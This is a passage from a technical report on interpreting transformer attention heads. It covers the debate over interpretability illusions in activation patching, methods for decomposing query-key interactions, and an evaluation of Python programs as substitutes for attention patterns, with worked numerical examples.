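Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

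Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch activates the second unit by adding to it part of the difference in the first, while the unit that carries $x$ still holds 1. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries $x$.

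The same thing can happen in the MLP layers of a transformer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions on the indirect-object task to carry the position signal, which the name movers use to avoid one of the two names. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, though Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The other was in the residual stream after the same layer.

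The measure is the share of the logit difference that a patch removes. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name, as a successful patch should make it do:

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
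| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing that direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output in normal operation, eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a pathway instead of revealing an existing one. After further checks of its role in the circuit, they accept the direction in the residual stream as a faithful representation of the position signal.

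Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions are discoveries about how networks distribute information, and a good method should find them. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects correct explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries $x$, but part of that unit's direction is also disconnected, meaning that changes along it don't affect the output. Patching the full direction gives 5, while patching it without the disconnected part gives 1.8 by their calculation, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

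That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas the patching formula assumes a length of one. The vector points in the same direction as the output weights, so once it is rescaled, patching along it transfers the whole output and gives 5. But the same is true of the direction that combines the first two units. With the rescaling, both directions pass the test, so in this tiny network it can't distinguish the illusory direction from the real one. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

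The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of such prompts right. They consider this a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with about 85% in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that shifts the difference by half may never change an answer by itself, but three such components together would.

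The distinction matters because a specification is a claim that the network uses a certain part for a certain purpose on ordinary inputs. A direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway doesn't support that claim, even if it gives good control over the output. Patching the whole component as well is an easy way to catch the problem, because the inserted activation is one that the network produced, and a dormant unit stays at its usual value.

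In the belief-tracking study, swapping whole vectors had the same effect as swapping the learned subspaces for both the answer pointer and the payload, so both pass this check. Whole-vector swaps can still produce combinations of tokens that would not occur in a real story, for example when the characters and objects change places but the drinks keep the old addresses.

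## Which features in the query and key make a head attend

The belief-tracking experiments did not isolate what any one head compares when a pointer matches an address. A specification can be more exact by giving the query and key entries as directions in activation space. Each direction represents a feature, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". The further the residual stream points along that direction, the more active the feature is.

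### Expanding the score

A head's attention score, $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$, combines the residual streams at two positions. Write each as a sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n b_n g_n + r_j$$

Here $f_m$ and $g_n$ are feature directions, $a_m$ and $b_n$ are their activations, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are whatever the features miss. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately, so we can multiply out the sums:

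$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \left(f_m^{T} W_{QK}\, g_n\right) + \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

The factor in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two directions. A positive factor raises the head's score for a pair of positions when $f_m$ is active at the query and $g_n$ at the key, and a negative factor lowers it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example with two such pairs. Claude Haiku 3.5 reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" and continues with "Sue". In the relevant heads, a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "the token after Mary". Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with itself. The two cross terms are weak, so we can set them to zero. The other numbers here are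 invented:

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature | Weight factor | Activation at "Sue" | Adds to score of "Sue" | Activation at first "Mary" | Adds to score of first "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | The token after "Mary" | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Aunt or uncle's name (1) | Aunt or uncle's name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 5 | | 2 |

If these were the only two positions, the softmax would give "Sue" 95% of the attention. Without the "Mary" feature in the query, the scores would be 1 for "Sue" and 2 for the other position, and "Sue" would get 27%. Without the aunt feature in the query, the scores would be 4 and 0, and "Sue" would get 98%. So the aunt feature raises the score of "Sue" but lowers its share of the attention, because it raises the other position's score more. The expansion explains each score exactly, but we have to compare scores across positions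 to explain the attention pattern.

### Query-key attributions

Kamath and colleagues developed their method because earlier attribution graphs took attention patterns as given. These graphs show how features in one layer influence features in later layers on a particular prompt. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". From this we can see that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to the first "Sally".

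The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kamath and colleagues trained one on the residual stream at every layer. They expand a head's score into pairs of these features, plus terms for a bias and for the autoencoder's error, and list the terms by size. To decide which heads to examine, they calculate how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph:

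$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T} W_{OV}\, v_s\right) A_{ts}$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the source and target features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. Having features at every layer keeps the analysis manageable because each connection then crosses only one attention layer. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers.

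In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The aunt-or-uncle feature is close to the key in the standard induction specification, "the previous token is Aunt", but it is more abstract because it would presumably also fit an uncle. Earlier heads supply this feature by attending from "Sally" to "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Position probably also matters, because "Sally" should match the nearest title if there are several, but Kamath and colleagues left that question open.

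They checked the key entry by scaling the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally" only where the selected heads compute their attention scores, leaving the values unchanged. With the feature removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required intervening in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, intervening in fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate, as in self-repair.

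Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while others, called discordance heads, do so when they don't. The team had hypothesised that the model might work out a banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of that. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" does the opposite. Adding a "red" feature to these heads' queries and suppressing a "yellow" one reversed both attention patterns and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, using a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart.

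The terms add up to the whole score only if the bias and error terms are included, and Kamath and colleagues give no overall figure for the error's share. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't explain how the model computes that feature because the error terms were large enough to hide the inputs from other tokens. They also have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter, such as the first "Mary" in the worked example.

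### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the need for a trained dictionary, but the researcher has to name the feature in advance. Their method works on a head's query and key vectors, $q$ and $k$:

1. Choose a variable on which a query and a key can match, such as the category that a prompt asks about.
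2. Collect many queries with keys that match, and average the matrix $qk^{T}$ to get $C^{+}$.
3. Do the same with keys that don't match to get $C^{-}$.
4. Subtract to get $\Delta C = C^{+} - C^{-}$. Anything that affects both kinds of key equally cancels.
5. Apply a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of paired directions, each pair with its own strength. The strong pairs show which directions carry the variable in the query and the key, and their number is the variable's dimension.

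For example, suppose a head has two-dimensional queries $(s, 1)$, where $s$ is +1 or −1 equally often. Matching keys are $(s, 1)$ and the others are $(-s, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out, and the method correctly finds a one-dimensional variable in the first coordinate.

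Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task with two known variables. When a head had enough room to represent the variables separately, the method found the right number of dimensions for both. Otherwise, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the true dimensions. Even with enough room, the heads split each variable into smaller independent parts, so the variables a researcher defines may not match the units the network uses.

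Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories tested took up a single dimension. To check these directions, they took one item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped only the parts of the two items' keys that lie along the five category directions. This moved much more attention to the wrong item than swapping five random dimensions did, but not all of it, so the keys must carry other features that the head uses.

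A second experiment separated two ways a head could find the right box in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", with nine objects in nine boxes. The head could match the order (the second object goes with the second box) or the object itself. The order variable resembles the ordering IDs in the belief-tracking study. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the keys along either set of directions moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping them along both sets moved most of it. The test for order used objects that had not served as queries when the researchers computed the directions, so the result doesn't depend on the particular words used as queries then.

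The method also splits the score itself. Lee and colleagues divide the query into a part along the order directions, a part along the object directions and a remainder, then multiply each by the keys:

$$\text{score} = \text{order part} + \text{object part} + \text{unexplained part}$$

They plot the three parts for each token of an example sentence but don't reduce them to a single percentage. Some of the score in the example remains unexplained. The example also shows errors that the final attention weights could hide, such as the order part favouring a wrong box. The sizes of the parts need careful interpretation because any overlap between the two sets of directions counts as order, which the researchers remove first. The object's larger contribution might also come just from its having more dimensions.

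### Signals whose removal stops a head attending

Another way to find the relevant features is to ask what would have to be missing for the attention not to happen. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, whose removal would stop a head from attending to a given token. They call the method attention-causal communication (ACC). The candidate directions come from the head's own weights, through a singular value decomposition of its QK matrix:

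$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each query direction $u_k$ has exactly one partner $v_k$ among the key directions, with strength $\sigma_k$, so there are no cross terms.

The first version of ACC chose components and directions separately. It also replaced the softmax with "relative attention", which Franco and Crovella define as how much a head prefers one token over the average of all the others. The successor, ACC++, appears in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026). It treats what one component writes along one direction as a separate candidate, called a signal, and uses the real softmax. To explain why a head attends from one position to another, it proceeds as follows:

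1. List every signal at the query position and what it adds to the score of each available key.
2. Raise all the scores gradually from zero to their real values, and add up how much each signal changes the attention weight along the way.
3. Remove the signal with the largest total, recompute the attention and continue down the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure for the keys, removing each signal from all competing positions at once.

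In the "Mary Sue" example, step 2 gives the "Mary" feature +0.60 and the aunt feature −0.15. These add up to 0.45, the increase in attention on "Sue" from an even split of 50% to 95%. Ranking by score alone would give the aunt feature positive credit.

For the indirect-object task, the threshold was 2.5 times an even share, or 12.5% when 20 positions are available. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, so a single run of the model yields a circuit for one prompt. These circuits are much smaller than those from the first version. On the indirect-object task, the averages were:

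| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the selected signals use only one direction. Franco and colleagues removed signals while the model was running, and this affected its performance on the task much more than removing random signals did. The residual stream hardly changed (its cosine similarity with the original stayed close to 0.99), so the effect is unlikely to come from giving later components unfamiliar inputs.

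The full list of signals accounts for the whole score, but the circuit contains only those removed before the attention fell below the threshold, so it can omit signals that also contributed. The removal test shows that the head needs the selected signals together to attend as it does. It doesn't show that they would produce the same attention on their own, so it doesn't measure an unexplained share that could be compared with a recovered loss. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its tracing stops at MLP layers.

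A language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on text where the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted its description more often for such text than for random text. By this criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive.

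### One task, several circuits

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so researchers can use it to test whether one circuit serves a whole task. Franco and colleagues traced indirect-object prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name in the sentence, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups, mostly by wording.

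The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals, but the signals that name mover 9.9 receives differ greatly between them. One prompt reads "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", so the answer is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer is the first name, that feature can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

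Wang and colleagues specify the name movers' keys with a single entry, "the names", for both orders. On this evidence, head 9.9 needs either a different key entry for each order or a more general variable that covers both. A list of heads would not show this difference, because head 9.9 appears in both circuits and copies the right name in each.

Translating the task gave a similar result. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then, less cleanly, by language. Many of the same heads take part in all four languages, but some of their signals are specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

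### Weight components that span heads

All three methods take a single head as given and look for features inside its query and key. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, question that starting point. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents. They trained the decomposition so that the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given text and keeps working when the others are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

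A query subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and can write to the query of every head in its layer. Write $\rho_c$ for the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads, and $w_c^h$ for what it writes in head $h$. The QK matrix of that head is then

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} \rho_c \left(w_c^h \cdot w_{c'}^h\right) \rho_{c'}^{T}$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. This has the same form as the expansion of the score, except that it divides the weights instead of the activations. The directions are the same for all heads in the layer, and only the number in brackets differs between them.

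The decomposition of the second layer, which has six heads, had 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use. None was confined to a single head, and most had weight in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence by itself, because a subcomponent could have weight in a head without doing anything useful there.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore tested previous-token attention directly. Head 1 in this layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend there. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the strength of an interaction between them can depend on distance. In several heads, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention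 to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this pair computes the previous-token behaviour and that the computation is spread across heads.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Different heads use this pair to attend to such tokens at different distances. So a head can take part in several behaviours, each of which can involve several heads.

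One query subcomponent is less widely spread, with most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and very little elsewhere. It matters mainly on verbs such as "is" and "seems" when they follow "it" or "there". A specification of head 3 would capture most of this behaviour, including its mistakes, such as attending from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Results from one small model and one decomposition method can't establish what the natural unit is in larger models. But Nam and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Causal Head Gating* and reached the compatible conclusion that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

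A head-level specification can still describe what a particular head does, because each head has its own softmax and its own OV circuit. For example, it can include the claims that head 1 attends mostly to the previous token and that a later head's key depends on what head 1 writes, both of which can be tested by substitution. Heads may even differ most in their values. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads involved in the previous-token behaviour read largely different parts of the residual stream, so they could share a matching rule while moving different information. A specification of head 1 can't support the claim that the model's previous-token behaviour belongs to that head, or that ablating the head would remove the behaviour. To support claims about the behaviour as a whole, the query and key entries would have to name the shared subcomponents and list every head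 through which they act.

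## Attention patterns replaced by Python programs

The methods in the previous section explain a head's attention through the features in its queries and keys. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead tried to predict attention patterns from the text alone. They had a language model write a Python program for every head in four pretrained transformers, then ran the transformers with some of the real patterns replaced by the programs' output. They report that programs can replace the patterns of 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss in question-answering performance. Whether the programs explain those heads depends partly on how much the heads mattered to the models' performance.

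The four models are GPT-2 small (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704), Llama-3B (672) and BERT-base (144). In BERT-base, unlike the other three, each position can also attend to later positions.

### From attention matrix to program

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and record each head's attention matrices.
2. Keep only the largest 2.5% of the weights, and list them in a prompt as pairs of tokens with their weights.
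3. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for Python functions that take the text and return an attention matrix. The functions may use standard libraries for numerical work and for grammatical analysis.
4. Rank the functions by how far their patterns diverge from the real ones. A function that doesn't run gets the worst possible score.
5. Show the language model where the leading function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on held-out stories.
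6. For each head, search the programs written for all the heads in the same model and pick the one that fits best.

The result was 1,664 programs, one per head, from fewer than 4,000 candidates and at a cost of about $150. A program for a head that always attends to the first token could be as short as this:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
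    return A
```

A Python program that computes a head's attention pattern directly from the text specifies less than a line of RASP does. RASP's `select` operation specifies what the keys and queries contain, which an earlier head may have computed. A Python program for a late head must also compute whatever the earlier layers would have supplied, so it can match the head's attention perfectly without specifying what the head reads.

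The second step may also hide what some heads do. In a 40-token text, a head that attends only to current and earlier positions has 820 possible pairs, and 2.5% of those is about 20. If the head usually attends to the first token, all 20 listed pairs could involve that token, and the prompt would contain no information about anything else the head does.

### Scoring a program on a 3×3 matrix

To measure the fit between a real pattern $A$ and a program's pattern $\hat A$, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU):

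$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head processes three tokens, and we compare it with the first-token program:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The smaller entries from each pair add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 3.5, so the IoU is 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. A previous-token program, whose first position attends to itself, would score 1.9 / 4.1, or 46%. Part of that score is guaranteed, because the first position can attend only to itself and every valid program therefore gets its row right.

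When the rows of both matrices sum to one, a program that puts a share $s$ of the attention in the right place has an IoU of $s/(2-s)$. An IoU of 69% therefore means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place, and an IoU of 79% means that about 88% is.

The score's weakness is that it counts every position equally. If a head attends to the first token from nine positions out of ten, and from the tenth to a name that the model needs, the first-token program scores 9 / 11, or 82%, although it is wrong at the only position where the head retrieves anything. This worry is realistic because Hayes and colleagues note that behaviour differs substantially within their groups of similar heads in Llama-3B, and they give the example of attention that goes mainly to the first token but occasionally does something else.

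### How well the programs fit

With the best program for each head, the mean IoU was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. Fits were noticeably worse in BERT, where one program added a diagonal stripe of attention that the real head lacks. In every model, the best programs beat random and uniform attention patterns.

An appendix describes the scores in Llama-3B as moderate compared with the close matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's mean being ten points higher. The scores behind the averages also vary widely, from 99% for the closest matches to below 40% for a substantial fraction of heads.

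Hayes and colleagues suggest that fits improve with size because heads in larger models are more specialized. Another possible explanation is that larger models have more heads that mostly attend to the first token, which almost any first-token program will fit. The appendix gives the second explanation some support, because a narrow set of recurring programs accounts for nearly all of Llama-3B.

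For many heads, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. This makes it more plausible that a small library of programs could describe a model, but it is weaker evidence about individual heads. The language model was not shown the head that the program now describes, so any purpose stated in the program's comments is a guess about a different head. Heads that fit the same general program may also share only a tendency to attend to the first token. Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs for GPT-2 into six categories using the programs' written descriptions, and first-token programs fit a substantial fraction of the model's heads.

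### Running the model with programs inside

For the substitution test, Hayes and colleagues replace the attention matrix with the program's output while the model is running. They call this an interchange intervention, although the program's pattern doesn't come from a second input. In this report's terms, the program is an idealised component, like the ideal induction pattern that Scherlis wrote into a two-layer model.

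As in Scherlis's test, the value and output matrices stay in place. The network also supplies the values, which in a late layer contain whatever the earlier layers have gathered at each position, so even a perfect result would leave the value and output entries of the specification blank.

They replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best fits. Their first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They could replace as many as 25% of the heads with programs while raising perplexity by only 16%, which adds about 0.15 to the loss. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text they had used to write and choose the programs. When they used a simple positional pattern instead, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they had replaced only 5% of the heads.

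Hayes and colleagues also ran the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, physical and social common sense, and cause and effect. Accuracy held up until programs had replaced about 30% to 40% of the heads. They conclude from this that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads.

Pairs of heads and programs with a higher IoU had a smaller rise in perplexity, and the rank correlation was stronger than 0.9 in every model. This justifies using the IoU to avoid harmful programs. But the pairs include many bad fits, which alone could produce a strong correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation whether an IoU of 85% is much safer than one of 75%.

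### Attention sinks and idle heads

A head might matter so little that replacing its pattern with a program's does no harm. Showing that the program's pattern does better than a simple positional one doesn't rule this out, because a bad pattern can do more damage than removing the head. Zero ablation of the same heads is a harder baseline to beat, especially when the heads attend mainly to an attention sink.

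An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention although its content is irrelevant. When no other token is relevant to a head, the head can attend to the sink, as induction heads do when there is no match. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it outputs little. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still gets high attention scores.

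A small example with invented numbers shows how a sink can make a program look better than it is. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, whose value is 0.1, and 10% on another token, whose value is 5:

| Substitution | IoU for this position | Head's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.59 | 0 |
| First-token program | 82% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Zero ablation | none | 0 | 0.59 |
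| Program that attends only to the other token | 5% | 5.00 | 4.41 |

The first-token program matches most of the head's attention but gets most of its output wrong, because the output comes mainly from the 10% of attention that the program leaves out. It does about as well as deleting the head (zero ablation). The wrong program does much worse than either, because it produces a full-strength output from a head that normally outputs almost nothing. A program can therefore easily beat a badly chosen pattern while barely improving on zero ablation.

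### How much a model loses without its sink heads

Other studies have zeroed heads directly, and their results suggest what the programs have to beat. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their average attention to the first token and zeroed the highest-scoring ones, sparing the first and last layers. Three of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy, are also among the six that Hayes and colleagues used. With a quarter of the heads zeroed, the results were:

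| Model | Perplexity | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, intact | 10.18 | 64.5% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, heads zeroed | 13.61 | 61.9% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 7.71 | 61.8% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heads zeroed | 20.55 | 58.9% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 52.4% |

Without any programs, Llama-3.1-8B lost one to three percentage points on the three shared benchmarks, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text more than doubled and it lost 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Stable accuracy on the easier benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a substitute does what the original heads did. Hayes and colleagues found that some of their models answered slightly better after the first few replacements, and they suggest this happened for the same reason that pruning sometimes helps.

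The perplexity results are more favourable to the programs. The 16% rise is much smaller than the 34% rise in Gemma or the 167% rise in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the models and texts differ, and simple stories are easy to predict, so a fair comparison would require zero ablation in the same model on the same stories.

Attention to the first token doesn't prove that a head is idle, though. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. They chose heads separately for each input, zeroed them, and counted how many they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. They could remove an average of 4.6% of heads when they chose them by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best alternative for each model. The most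 reliable alternative was the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention to the first token identified 8.3% of heads as removable, well short of 30% to 40%. So sinks probably don't account for everything the programs achieved, but we can't tell from the attention pattern alone which of the replaced heads were idle.

Even an idle head may be part of how a model works. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks help a model avoid mixing information between positions too much. On this view, an idle head is useful because it adds almost nothing, and zero ablation preserves that.

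### The average pattern as a baseline

A program is supposed to capture how a head's attention depends on the text, so an obvious baseline is a pattern that doesn't depend on the text, such as the head's own average. But the random, uniform and positional baselines are not fitted to individual heads in this way.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, had already run this substitution on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention matrix over a set of texts and used the average for every input. They froze the rest of the model and trained a small classifier on top to measure what the model could still do. Replacing the matrices in half of the heads made little or no difference on most tasks, and replacing them in all heads lowered performance by 8% on average. About 90% of the average patterns had most positions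 attending to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special marker tokens.

Zeroed patterns did worse than average patterns, but the gap depended heavily on the task. Replacing every head's pattern in RoBERTa-base with an average pattern lowered the score for recognising names of people and places from 0.92 to 0.89, while replacing them all with zeros lowered it to 0.57. For judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.82 with average patterns and 0.80 with zeros, so even a good substitute would score only slightly better than zeros on this task.

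These results don't transfer directly to models that generate text. The trained classifier could adapt to the altered activations, which makes the test lenient, and the better models lost more from the replacement. Still, a program that uses the text as input should outperform the head's fixed average pattern before it counts as an explanation of how the head responds to text.

### What "30–40% explained" amounts to

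The figure is the number of heads whose attention can be replaced by programs without a significant loss on six benchmarks. The order of replacement favours the programs, since the best-fitting heads are replaced first and heads with a simple first-token pattern are among the easiest to fit. The test replaces only the attention pattern, which is half of what each head does.

A more informative score would compare the programs with zero ablation of the same heads, using the recovered-loss formula with the zeroed model as the baseline. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00 and the programs raise it to 2.15, which is a 16% rise in perplexity. The programs would recover 0% if zero ablation also raised the loss to 2.15, but 75% if it raised the loss to 2.60.

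"Attend to the first token" can be a correct, though very short, description of a head that really is idle, but it may be correct only for the texts in the test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier result in Llama-2-7B, where the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code. A program chosen using children's stories could miss everything such a head does when the text is code.

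### Simplified heads on new kinds of text

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this kind of failure directly. They simplified attention heads, checked that the simplified model matched the original on familiar inputs, and then compared the two on unfamiliar ones. They used three simplifications:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
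- **Clusters.** Sort the keys and queries into groups, and replace each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the position with the highest score.

The first two depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues fitted them to 1,000 training sequences. The third is a fixed rule.

The first models had two layers, each with one attention head, and learned to complete balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth, and the second-layer head uses it to find the bracket that needs closing. The models were perfect on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on unfamiliar arrangements, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

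The simplified model, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions in the second-layer keys and queries, made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly always right, so a researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

This seems to happen because the strongest directions encode depth only coarsely. One mainly distinguishes odd depths from even ones. This helps, because an even number of symbols always separates a bracket from its partner, but it can't distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. The simplified head's mistakes fit this explanation, since when it was wrong, it usually attended to a position an even number of places from the right one. Finer information about depth lies in weaker directions, which matter little on short, familiar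 strings.

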